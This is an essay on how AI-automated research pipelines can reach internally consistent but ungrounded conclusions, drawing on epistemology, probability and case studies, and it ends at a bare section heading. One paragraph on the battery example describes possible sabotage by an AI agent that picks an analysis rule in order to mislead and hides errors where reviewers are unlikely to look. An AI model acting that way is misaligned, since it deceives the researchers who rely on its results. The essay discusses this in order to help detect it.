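# Internally coherent but ungrounded conclusions in AI-automated research

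## What a coherent but ungrounded conclusion is

In automated research, artificial intelligence (AI) systems do work that scientists used to do themselves, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments, analysing data and writing papers. A research agent is an AI model that plans and carries out such steps with tools such as code, search and simulators. A research pipeline is the sequence of steps from question to published claim: idea, experiment, analysis, write-up and review. When agents do most of the work, each step uses the output of the one before it, and the same model often does both. The results may then fit together well and still be false, because they were never tested against anything outside the pipeline.

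A set of claims is coherent to the extent that the claims are consistent and support or explain one another. They are consistent if they could all be true together. They support one another if accepting some makes the rest more probable. They have explanatory fit if some of them, usually a proposed mechanism, account for the others. A reader can judge all of this from the documents alone.

A conclusion is grounded if it would have come out differently had the relevant evidence been different. Grounding is harder to see than coherence because it is a property of the process that led to the conclusion, and even a careful reading of the finished paper may not reveal it. Checking for it requires asking, or preferably testing, what the same process would have produced from other evidence. A grounded conclusion can still be false if the sample was unrepresentative by chance, and an ungrounded one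 can be true by luck. Coherence still has value. Scientists are right to be suspicious of a result that contradicts well-tested ones, and agreement does make a claim more probable under certain conditions, chiefly that the sources are independent.

### The pipeline and its checks

An internal check uses only what the pipeline already contains, such as its own text, its models' beliefs or another copy's opinion. The result of an outside check depends on something the pipeline does not control, such as new measurements or hidden test data. Most stages of a pipeline allow both. The AI Scientist, a system for machine-learning research, is a convenient example. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

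The system first builds an archive of research ideas, each with a title, a justification and an experimental plan. It then searches a database of scientific papers and discards ideas too close to existing work. The model's rating of an idea as promising is an internal check, while the search is an outside check on novelty. The search is a weak check on truth, because published papers can be wrong and the model was trained on many of them. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) cites an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist that found its literature review weak and its experiments prone to failure.

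The experiment stage produces results that the pipeline's own reasoning doesn't determine, such as whether code crashes or how well a trained model scores. But the agent still chooses what to run, what to measure and which runs to keep. In one mode, The AI Scientist tries many versions of its code in a branching search, and the best performer of each stage becomes the starting point of the next. If the same data are used both to select the winner and to measure it, part of the winner's score is luck. The usual remedy is a held-out test, which is hidden from those who develop a method and used only to judge it. A simulator that the agent wrote itself only works out the consequences of the agent's own assumptions, so its results are an internal check no matter how many times it runs.

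At the analysis stage, a second agent can rerun the code or comment on the statistics. AI systems have become very good at rerunning code. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can replicate a published paper's results from its code and data, and success rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to near the ceiling fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A rerun confirms that the code produces the reported numbers, but it doesn't detect a bad choice in the code or a flaw in the data. Running the analysis on null data is a stronger test. Null data have had the signal removed, for example by shuffling, so a sound analysis should find nothing. Whoever removed the signal knows the right answer in advance, and the pipeline can't influence that answer.

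The write-up stage adds almost no outside check. The AI Scientist fills in a conference template from its own notes and plots, then does 20 rounds of searching for literature to cite, writing a justification for each citation. Reading each cited paper to see whether it supports the sentence citing it would be an outside check, and a useful one, because Yamada and colleagues list inaccurate citations among the failures.

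In the last stage, review, the system's Automated Reviewer produces five reviews of a paper and then a sixth verdict that combines them. It predicted conference decisions about as accurately as human reviewers did, but it was more lenient. It accepted 45 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, and 52 percent of the rejected papers from 2025, which it could not have seen in training. Human reviewers in an experiment at another conference accepted 17 percent of rejected papers. The Automated Reviewer also rejected far fewer of the accepted papers (17 percent, compared with 52 percent for human reviewers). Leniency is the worse fault in a filter meant to stop false claims. The five reviews are also likely to have correlated errors, which are mistakes that several researchers or checkers tend to make together, so their agreement counts for less. Finally, the accuracy figures measure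 agreement with conference decisions, which are an imperfect guide to whether a paper's claims are true.

Yamada and colleagues also sent three papers to human reviewers at a conference workshop that accepted 70 percent of submissions. One scored above the average acceptance threshold. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage and looked at whether the code did what the paper described. That human selection was an outside check that a fully automated pipeline would lack.

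Other systems use outside checks at different stages. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) compares Google's Co-Scientist, whose hypotheses human collaborators tested in the laboratory, with ScientistTwo, which relied on AI reviewers and on human scoring of a subset of its papers. An automated pipeline can still be tested against outside evidence, but much depends on which checks its builders keep.

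### An invented example

Suppose a company asks five agents whether a new coating makes battery cells last longer, and the coating actually does nothing. The first agent reads about coatings on similar cells and writes a background note predicting a 20 percent gain, from 1,000 charging cycles to 1,200. The second builds a simulator that assumes this gain. A technician has run ten coated and ten uncoated cells until they failed, and the third agent analyses the measurements. Because some cells are always defective, it discards any cell whose lifetime is more than 15 percent away from the simulator's prediction for its type. The fourth agent writes the paper and the fifth reviews it.

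The ten coated cells lasted 760, 820, 880, 920, 960, 1,040, 1,080, 1,120, 1,180 and 1,240 cycles. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the uncoated cells had the same ten lifetimes.

| Cells | Average of all ten | Prediction | Range kept | Cells kept | Average of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coated | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,020 to 1,380 | 5 | 1,132 |
| Uncoated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 to 1,150 | 6 | 1,000 |

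The paper reports a gain of 13 percent and explains it by a chemical mechanism taken from the background note. The reviewing agent reruns the code and gets 1,132 again. It observes that the result agrees in direction with both the literature and the simulator, and that a gain somewhat below the prediction looks realistic. The conclusion is false, even though all five documents are consistent and support one another, and the mechanism explains the measurements.

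The conclusion is also ungrounded, because the discarding rule keeps only coated cells that lasted at least 1,020 cycles. The reported average therefore cannot fall below 1,020, whatever the coating does. If the coating had shortened every coated cell's life by 5 percent, the rule would have kept four cells with an average of 1,097 cycles, and the paper would have reported a gain of 10 percent. A check with null data would have exposed the fault in minutes, because swapping the labels "coated" and "uncoated" produces the same 13 percent gain for the cells now labelled coated. Testing a fresh batch of cells, with a rule for defects that doesn't use the prediction, would also have exposed it.

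This failure differs from fabrication because nobody in the example invented a number. Asking for the raw files or rerunning the code exposes fabricated results, but here the files exist and the code works. The failure also differs from random error, which pushes results up as often as down, so repetition tends to cancel it. Repeating the battery study with a thousand cells would give a similar gain with a narrower margin of error, and everyone would become more confident in a false conclusion. Sabotage by an AI could produce the same documents, if an agent chose the discarding rule in order to mislead. Sabotage differs in intent, which matters for detection because a saboteur can place its errors where it expects nobody to look. The agents in the example had no such aim, and each did something that a hurried human analyst might also have done.

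### Claims, bodies of papers and paradigms

The battery result is a single claim, and one good outside check can settle it. An error in it becomes harder to correct once other papers build on it. A second study may reuse the discarding rule, a third may calibrate its simulator to the 13 percent, and a survey article may then average all three. A hundred papers that rely on one faulty rule provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones, and retesting one of the dependent papers may not show where the error started. Correcting the literature then requires tracing which results depend on which others.

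Some conclusions can only be drawn from a whole body of research. Alignment research, for example, studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. People who use this research may want an overall safety assessment from it, meaning an estimate of the probability that an AI system is safe to deploy. No single experiment tests that estimate directly.

The largest scale is the paradigm, meaning the shared assumptions, methods and standards within which a field does its research. Researchers rely on it to judge which questions are worth asking and which measures count as answers. If every battery laboratory counts charging cycles in a warm room, none of them will find that a coating fails in winter. Each paper may be properly grounded in its measurements while the field is still wrong about which batteries to put in cars. A possible example from human research, which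 economists have argued over, is the DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model, a macroeconomic model derived from optimising agents, markets in equilibrium and random shocks. An outside check is hardest to arrange at this scale, because the paradigm also shapes what people would count as an outside check.

### Why the danger varies by field

Mathematics is the most favourable case. A proof assistant is a program that checks a formal proof step by step against fixed rules of logic. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, and no new observation is necessary. This holds even if the agents that wrote the proof all share the same blind spots, because the check does not depend on their judgement.

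A formal theorem may still fail to capture what its author meant. For example, someone might define a class of objects by contradictory conditions and then prove that every object in the class has some property. The proof is valid because the class is empty. In some proof assistants, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 minus 5 is 0, and a familiar-looking formula may have an unexpected meaning. Someone who understands the subject has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, and such attention is becoming scarce. Torres (2026), in *No. 033*, a newsletter on AI in science, counted seven essays and reports from mathematics in a single week on what the profession should do as AI-generated proofs and manuscripts pile up faster than people can read them.

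A claim about the world has no equivalent of the proof checker. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) contrast scientific data analysis with software. A programming agent can test each version of its program, and every failed test rules something out. An agent analysing a fixed set of biological data can also iterate very quickly, but each iteration mostly adds another defensible interpretation of the same data. They argue that only new experiments reliably narrow the set of explanations.

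They illustrated this with a national health survey from 2017–2018. They told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and told another to find no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods but could vary the weighting, the sample and the adjustment for other factors. Both succeeded. The first found that each additional 10 nanomoles per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006), while the second found practically no change (p = 0.855). Both agents used the same survey data, so their instructions determined their conclusions.

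The two estimates conflict less than the two conclusions do. Rescaled to the same unit, the second agent's 95 percent interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which just includes the first agent's figure. The second agent had found an imprecise estimate and could present it as the absence of an effect. I think Fa and Culjak also state the general point a little too strongly. In their own example, a later round of the same survey, withheld from both agents, could have counted against one agent's conclusion without any new laboratory work.

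In fields between these extremes, an outside check is possible but slow or expensive. Automated laboratories shorten the wait in some of these fields. AutoDNA, a system that Torres describes, runs DNA experiments across more than 20 types of instrument while people only restock the reagents. Checking is easier in machine learning than in most sciences because the experiments run on a computer, although a high benchmark score may not mean what the researchers hope. Checking is hardest for questions whose decisive observation comes late or only once, such as how an economy will respond to a policy nobody has tried, or how an AI system will behave when it has far more power than in any test.

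### How far research is automated in late 2026

The clearest figures come from AI companies' reports on their own research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

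That share is falling. In October, agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The estimates ranged by type of work from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. For its September figures, OpenAI had used an AI classifier to decide whether the agents had succeeded, and had included only tasks whose outcome it could establish.

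Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. METR, an outside evaluator, later examined the company with privileged access and found that it was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). Readers can check little of the reasoning behind this finding because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment adds that much of this evidence allowed several plausible interpretations.

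Elsewhere in science, AI mostly assists researchers. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used some form of AI every day. The scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) looked at how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that they asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They may have checked some of the remaining answers at the bench or in the library, which chat logs would not show.

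## When agreement is evidence of truth

The reviewing agent in the battery example accepted a false result partly because it agreed with the literature and the simulator. Scientists also reason from agreement, and they are often right to. Philosophers have studied when this works, mostly in debates about coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Fit alone can't be enough to show that beliefs are true. Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality, yet is usually not true. Whether agreement is evidence of truth also depends on how the agreeing reports came about.

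### Unreliable witnesses

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report supports the story only slightly, but together they can make it highly probable. A witness who is lying or mistaken could tell any of many false stories, so two such witnesses would hardly ever tell the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes a passage in which Lewis compares such a coincidence to repeatedly drawing the one white marble from a very large lot.

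A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose robbers escaped in one of a town's 1,000 cars. Each witness has a 10 percent chance of having read the number plate, and otherwise names a car at random. If one witness names a particular car, the probability that it is the robbers' car rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. If a second witness independently names the same car, the probability rises to 93 percent, and a third independent match raises it above 99.9 percent.

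Now suppose that everyone in town distrusts the mayor, and that witnesses who didn't read the plate name the mayor's car half the time. If two witnesses name it, its probability rises only from 0.1 percent to 0.15 percent, because witnesses who never spoke to each other still tend to make the same mistake. Lewis's argument therefore requires that witnesses make different errors as well as that they don't confer. AI models trained on much the same text may answer without conferring and still make the same errors, and researchers have found that such models do tend to do this.

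Lewis held that each report must have at least a little credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in a 1985 book, thought this unnecessary. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will "dictate the hypothesis of truth telling as the only available explanation". If BonJour was right, a body of research could be credible because its results agree, even if no single result was credible on its own.

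### Huemer's theorem

Michael Huemer showed in 1997 that BonJour's claim conflicts with probability theory, at least on the most natural reading. Let A be a claim, let R₁ be the first witness's report that A is true, and let R₂ be the second's. All probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem has two conditions:

- No individual credibility: P(A | R₁) = P(A) and P(A | R₂) = P(A).
- Conditional independence: P(R₂ | R₁, A) = P(R₂ | A) and P(R₂ | R₁, not-A) = P(R₂ | not-A).

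Under the first condition, hearing one report alone does not change the probability of A. Under the second condition, someone who already knew whether A was true would learn nothing about the second report from hearing the first. Together, these conditions imply that P(A | R₁, R₂) = P(A), so the agreement does not change the probability of A.

The proof is short. By Bayes' theorem, P(A | R₁) = P(A) × P(R₁ | A) / P(R₁). The first condition makes this equal to P(A), so P(R₁ | A) = P(R₁). A report that is as probable given A as it is overall must also be as probable given not-A, which means that P(R₁ | A) = P(R₁ | not-A). The same holds for R₂. Conditional independence then allows the separate probabilities to be multiplied:

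P(R₁, R₂ | A) = P(R₁ | A) × P(R₂ | A) = P(R₁ | not-A) × P(R₂ | not-A) = P(R₁, R₂ | not-A)

The pair of reports is equally probable whether A is true or false, so by Bayes' theorem it leaves the probability of A unchanged.

Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, gives an example that meets both conditions. Tim and Tam watch an event, but each decides what to report by tossing a fair coin. Both coins land heads, so they both report that the event happened. Their agreement is no evidence that it did, and neither would be the agreement of a thousand such witnesses, because the reports don't depend on what happened. They are therefore ungrounded in the sense of the previous section.

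Lewis's weaker position still holds. If the reports are conditionally independent and each has some credibility, two that agree support the claim more than either does alone. Agreement between reports that have no credibility of their own adds no support.

Huemer himself came to think that the theorem does not refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he argues that the independence condition was meant to exclude witnesses who copy each other, and that a weaker condition is enough to do this. The weaker condition is that, once the first witness has asserted A, the second is more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false.

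Agreement between two witnesses can be evidence even when neither report is evidence on its own. Suppose A has a prior probability of 1/2. If A is true, the witnesses always act alike, both asserting A half the time and both staying silent otherwise. If A is false, each tosses a separate fair coin to decide whether to assert A. A single witness asserts A half the time in either case, so one report doesn't change the probability of A. But both assert A with probability 1/2 if it is true and 1/4 if it is false, so when both assert it, the probability of A rises to 2/3.

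The probability of A also rises to 2/3 when both witnesses are silent, and Huemer shows that every case of this kind has the same odd feature. To fix this, he redefines what it means for a single report to lack credibility. On the new definition, the probability of A must stay the same when one witness asserts A and the other does not.

The remedy restores most of what Lewis wanted. Under the revised conditions, a report heard before the other witness has spoken always raises the probability of A, because the case where only the first witness asserts A is equally probable whether or not A is true, and the case where both do is more probable if A is true. Each report therefore has some credibility in the ordinary sense. The disagreement also matters less for automated research than for the theory of knowledge, because AI models are right often enough that their reports deserve some credibility,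 and their independence is much more doubtful.

### Whether more coherent means more probable

Even if the sources are independent and somewhat credible, the more coherent of two sets of claims isn't necessarily more likely to be true. Two groups of philosophers have proved that this holds for any measure of coherence that uses only the probabilities of the claims themselves. One such measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Another, by Tomoji Shogenji, divides the same probability by the product of the claims' separate probabilities, and so gives higher scores to agreement on something specific.

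Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare two sets of three claims, with one independent source reporting each claim. Let x be the probability that a source reports a false claim divided by the probability that it reports a true one, and let the source's reliability be 1 − x. If aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of the claims are false, then the probability that all three are true, given the reports, is

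a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true, given reports (reliability 0.9) | All true, given reports (reliability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The second set is more probable than the first if the sources are good, but less probable if they are poor. With good sources, the main danger is that a single claim is false, which is more likely in the first set. Poor sources can easily be wrong twice, which counts against the second set. A measure of coherence doesn't depend on how reliable the sources are, so whichever set it ranks as more coherent will be the less probable one at some level of reliability.

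Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proves a similar result for the simplest case, in which two witnesses report the same claim. Each witness is either fully reliable, with probability r, or answers at random. If the claim's prior probability is h, its probability after both reports is

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

If one claim has a prior probability of 0.10 and another has 0.30, agreement raises them to 0.33 and 0.45 when r is 0.1. When r is 0.8, the order reverses and they rise to 0.995 and 0.989, because agreement on the less expected claim is harder to attribute to chance. A measure that never ranks such cases wrongly must give them all the same score, so it carries no information about them.

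These results mean that a reader can't tell which of two bodies of papers is more likely to be true just from how well each one fits together. The reader also needs to know how reliable the sources are, which the papers' contents don't reveal.

*On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven, 2006) sets out five replies for coherentists. One is to call the problematic pairs equally coherent, which is consistent but makes a coherence theory less useful, because it then gives no guidance in those cases. A better reply is to change what is held fixed when comparing sets. Bovens and Hartmann compared sets with the same probability of being wholly true, while Meijs and Douven would hold fixed the probability of each separate claim. They knew of no counterexample under that rule, but had no proof that none exists. They also observe that both impossibility results depend on particular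 definitions of a witness's reliability.

Meijs and Douven's last reply makes this an empirical question. People often judge how coherent a story is before they can say how probable it is, and for some people and some subjects those judgements may be a reliable guide to the truth. Meijs and Douven were unwilling to assume this. The same question can be tested for AI models by checking whether the sets of claims that a model rates as coherent are true more often than other sets.

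According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gregory Wheeler questions the independence conditions and suggests asking whether coherence indicates that the sources are reliable, rather than that their reports are true. Independence is a strong assumption. Two laboratories that buy reagents from one supplier are not independent even if they never communicate, and how much their agreement supports their conclusion depends on what causes it. This objection limits the reach of the impossibility results, but it hardly helps anyone who wants to infer truth from agreement alone, because they would also have to know what caused the agreement.

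The entry also describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which more coherent sets were usually more probable, on almost every established measure of coherence. Coherence is thus a fallible guide to truth under favourable conditions. Incoherence is often a good reason to look for a mistake, so an AI reviewer that finds contradictions in a paper is useful.

### An explanatory model of agreement

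Poston's reply is more radical because it replaces probability with a different formal model, adapted from the philosopher Paul Thagard. Thagard treats coherence as the problem of deciding which statements to accept and which to reject. A hypothesis and the evidence it explains form a positive constraint, and in Poston's version, accepting both satisfies it. Two contradictory hypotheses form a negative constraint, and accepting one and rejecting the other satisfies it. The best solution satisfies the most constraints, and Thagard's program ECHO searches for it.

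Poston applies the method to witnesses of unknown reliability. With a single witness, "she is truthful" and "she is misleading" explain her report equally well, and each solution scores 2. With two witnesses, the solution must also explain why they agree and why nobody saw them in contact. The solution in which both are truthful and independent scores 12, the highest score. Poston concludes, as BonJour did, that agreement can support a claim even when a single report does not.

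However, the truthful solution wins by only one constraint. The solution in which both witnesses are misleading and have colluded satisfies 11, and the two would tie without the evidence that nobody saw the witnesses in contact, which independence explains. Poston's model also has no hypothesis for witnesses who make the same error without any contact, as the townspeople who suspected the mayor did and as copies of one AI model easily could.

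Olsson doubts that the change of framework avoids the impossibility results, since Thagard himself found that translation between his networks and probabilistic ones is possible in principle. One of Thagard's principles, data priority, also gives statements of what someone observed a degree of acceptability of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classes his theory as a weak form of foundationalism, the view that some beliefs have support that doesn't come from other beliefs. The analysing agent in the battery example violated data priority because it used the simulator's prediction to decide which measurements to keep.

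### Five passed checks

Users of a research pipeline need to decide how much a series of passed checks should raise their confidence in a claim. Suppose 30 percent of a pipeline's unchecked claims are true, and a true claim passes a check with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.3. A claim has now passed five checks.

The answer depends on whether the checks can fail separately. Let h be the prior probability, t and f the probabilities that a true and a false claim pass one check, and n the number of checks. Let c be the probability that all the checks share a single outcome, for instance because the same model runs them and notices the same things each time. Then the probability of n passes is

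- for a true claim: T = c × t + (1 − c) × tⁿ
- for a false claim: F = c × f + (1 − c) × fⁿ

and the probability that the claim is true, given that it passed them all, is

h × T / (h × T + (1 − h) × F)

| Case | T / F | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks (c = 0) | 243 | 0.99 |
| One-half chance of a shared outcome (c = 0.5) | 4.9 | 0.68 |
| Always a shared outcome (c = 1) | 3 | 0.56 |
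| False claims pass as often as true ones (f = t) | 1 | 0.30 |

In the first row, each pass multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 3, so five passes multiply them by 243. In the third row, five passes count for exactly as much as one. Huemer draws the same distinction between two witnesses who each assert a claim and one witness who asserts it twice. The last row is an instance of his theorem. The reviewing agent's rerun of the battery analysis belongs in that row, since working code produces the same numbers whether or not the coating has any effect.

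In the second row, perhaps the most realistic, the probability that the claim is true peaks at just over 0.68 after four passes, then falls to 0.64 after ten and 0.59 after twenty. It falls because a true claim would fail at least one of twenty independent checks 88 percent of the time, so an unbroken run of passes is a sign that the checks are copies of one another. After only five passes, the probability that the checks share one outcome has risen from 50 to 73 percent. Passing one more check of the same quality, but independent of the others, would raise the claim's probability from 0.68 to 0.86. Someone with a limited budget should therefore add a different kind of check before adding more of the same kind.

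How strongly agreement supports a claim also depends on how often false claims pass. By the acceptance rates in the previous section, an acceptance from The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer multiplies the odds that the conference would accept the paper by about 1.8 (83 percent divided by 45 percent). For human reviewers the factor is about 2.8 (48 percent divided by 17 percent), so an acceptance from one of them is stronger evidence that the conference would agree. The factors for whether a paper is correct could be quite different, since conferences also reject papers that are correct but dull.

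Researchers can estimate f by feeding a pipeline null data, or claims known to be false, and measuring how often false claims pass. They can estimate c by giving several checkers the same faulty papers and measuring how often they miss the same faults. Without these estimates, readers can conclude little from the number of passed checks.

### Communities that share their results

The calculation above takes the checks as given and only adds them up. But researchers also choose what to investigate next, partly based on earlier results, so an early error can keep them from finding the evidence that would have corrected it.

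In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman simulated groups of researchers choosing between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Researchers use whichever method they currently think is better, see their own results and those of their neighbours in a network, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Fully connected groups reached agreement faster than groups arranged in a ring, but more often settled on the worse method.

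An invented example with five laboratories shows the mechanism. An old treatment works for 50 percent of patients. A new one works for either 60 or 40 percent, and the laboratories don't know which. The true figure is 60. Three laboratories think the new treatment is twice as likely to be better as to be worse, and each tries it on ten patients. The other two are sceptical and keep using the old treatment. In the three laboratories that try the new treatment, it works for six, three and four patients respectively.

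If all five laboratories see every result, they learn of 13 successes in 30. The three optimists' probability that the new treatment is better falls from 67 to 28 percent, and they give it up. Nobody tests it any more, so no later result can correct the mistake. If the laboratories are instead arranged in a ring, with the two sceptics on either side of the optimist that had six successes, the other two optimists still give up. But the laboratory with six successes sees only its own results, so its confidence rises to 82 percent and it carries on testing.

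Before any results are in, the chance that all three optimists give up after the first round is about 10 percent in the fully connected group and 2 percent in the ring. But the ring learns more slowly when the early results are good.

Zollman later applied the idea to stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study reported finding no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. The history fits the model, although a single case can't show that less communication would have helped.

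Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied with *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They varied the model's settings and found that sparse networks help only in a narrow range where learning is hard because the two methods are nearly equal, the samples are small and the researchers are few. Outside that range, the fully connected group is about as accurate and learns faster. Likewise, if each of the laboratories above treats 100 patients instead of ten, the chance that all three optimists give up after the first round is below 1 in 5,000 in both networks, and the difference between the networks no longer matters.

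AI research agents that can easily run thousands of experiments are mostly outside the dangerous range. Agents that share a memory and choose between resource-intensive experiments, with small effects and few repetitions, may well be inside it. Neither set of simulations includes a flaw that affects everyone's data in the same way. More data would not remove such a flaw, so the reply by Rosenstock and her co-authors is no reason to worry less about it.

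### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had assumed was true. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The formula has n variables, each true or false, and consists of clauses that mention at most three variables each. Trying every combination of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms had reduced the base of this exponential to about 1.3, but none had eliminated the exponential growth. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured around 2000 that no algorithm could. A "strong" version of the hypothesis added that, as clauses get longer, no algorithm does much better than trying every combination.

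Researchers built a large body of work around the two conjectures, proving that if the hypothesis holds, other problems need at least a certain amount of time. For many problems this limit matched the best known algorithm, so the hypothesis explained why progress had stopped there. Decades of failed attempts to solve 3-SAT faster also supported it, but they were probably weaker evidence than their number suggested, because the people who made them had learned many of the same techniques.

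OpenAI released its AI's refutation on October 26, according to the New York Times article *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that the proof had been checked with the proof assistant Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

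The strong version was refuted along with the original, and many results about the difficulty of other problems lost their support. Some of those results are now known to be wrong. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane had proved in 2001 that 3-SAT and several other problems, such as colouring a network with three colours, either all have algorithms of this faster kind or all lack them, so all of these problems are now known to have such algorithms. For other problems, the refutation removes the reason to believe in a limit but does not provide a faster algorithm.

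The conditional theorems are all still true, because a proof that a hypothesis implies a result remains valid when the hypothesis turns out to be false. Whether P equals NP also remains open, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far too slow to count as efficient. Results that assume only that P and NP differ are therefore unaffected. Because the papers stated the hypothesis in their theorems, readers can tell which results depended on it. Readers of the later battery papers that reused the discarding rule would not be able to tell which results depended on that rule.

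The case is evidence that AI models can do more than repeat what their field believes. The models had presumably learned from a literature that treated the hypothesis as a standard assumption, and they refuted it anyway. But this happened in mathematics, where a proof checker can verify a proof even if the result contradicts the whole literature. In a field without one, a reviewing agent might have seen the same disagreement with the literature as an error to correct.

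## Macroeconomic models and the DSGE debate

Macroeconomists study whole economies, so they can rarely settle a dispute by experiment. A central bank can't raise interest rates in one copy of a country and leave them unchanged in another. Since the 1980s, most academic macroeconomists have worked with DSGE models, which must meet a strict standard of internal consistency. Every household and firm in the model pursues a stated goal as well as its circumstances allow, all their plans are compatible, and their expectations agree with the model's forecasts.

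Korinek (2015), in *Thoughts on DSGE Macroeconomics*, describes how this standard became a condition of entry to the field. He sometimes uses DSGE models himself, and reports that some colleagues dismiss any other kind of model as unscientific. An unwritten rule also forbids calling a two-period model a DSGE model, even if it is dynamic and stochastic and has a general equilibrium.

### The Lucas critique

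The standard had a good justification. Until the 1970s, macroeconomic models consisted mainly of relationships that economists had fitted to past data. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such relationships can break down when a government acts on them, because people change their expectations and then their behaviour.

In a made-up economy, unemployment is 5 percent minus half of any inflation beyond what people expected. For decades people expect 2 percent inflation. An economist who studies this period finds that unemployment equals 6 minus half the inflation rate, and advises the government to accept 6 percent inflation in exchange for 3 percent unemployment. This works until people come to expect 6 percent inflation. Unemployment then returns to 5 percent, while inflation stays at 6 percent. More data from the same period would not have helped the economist, because the formula would have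 fitted it just as well.

Lucas's followers therefore built models from things that policy changes don't affect, mainly people's preferences and the available technology. A model that derives behaviour from these can, in principle, predict the effects of an untried policy. Economists thus adopted the consistency standard to make better predictions about the world.

Korinek accepts Lucas's argument but thinks it supports DSGE models less than many economists suppose. Central banks also responded to the argument by adding expectations to their older models, without deriving everything from individual choices. Korinek sees Lucas's argument as one case of a more general rule that a model gives wrong answers if it leaves out something that changes, and DSGE models also leave out a great deal.

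### How economists build and estimate a DSGE model

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published the first influential model of this kind, the real business cycle model, in 1982. In this model, a recession is an efficient response to a setback in technology, so governments that try to prevent one do harm. Later "New Keynesian" models added prices and wages that adjust slowly, which allows monetary policy to affect output for a while. The standard example is Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters's 2007 model of the US economy. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, by the statisticians McDonald and Shalizi (2022), explains how to estimate it.

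The economist first writes down what households and firms want and what limits them, such as a budget. Calculus gives the conditions for their best choices. One of these conditions links households' spending today to their expected future spending and the interest rate. The full set of equations is usually too hard to solve exactly, so the economist finds the steady state, in which the economy grows at a constant rate, and approximates the equations by linear ones close to it. Solving these for expectations that match the model's own forecasts gives a system of the form

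zₜ = d + T zₜ₋₁ + H sₜ

where zₜ is the state of the economy in quarter t and sₜ contains that quarter's random shocks. The numbers in d, T and H depend on the model's parameters, such as how often firms change their prices.

The Smets-Wouters model has seven shocks, including shocks to technology, government spending and monetary policy. Economists fit it to seven data series: the growth of output, consumption, investment and real wages, plus inflation, hours worked and the interest rate. McDonald and Shalizi count 59 parameters. Five are fixed and 18 follow from the others, which leaves 36 to estimate. The economist chooses a prior distribution for each of these, which describes the values that seem plausible before looking at the data. A computer then searches for parameter values that make the observed data probable without being too far from the priors.

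### Romer on shocks and identification

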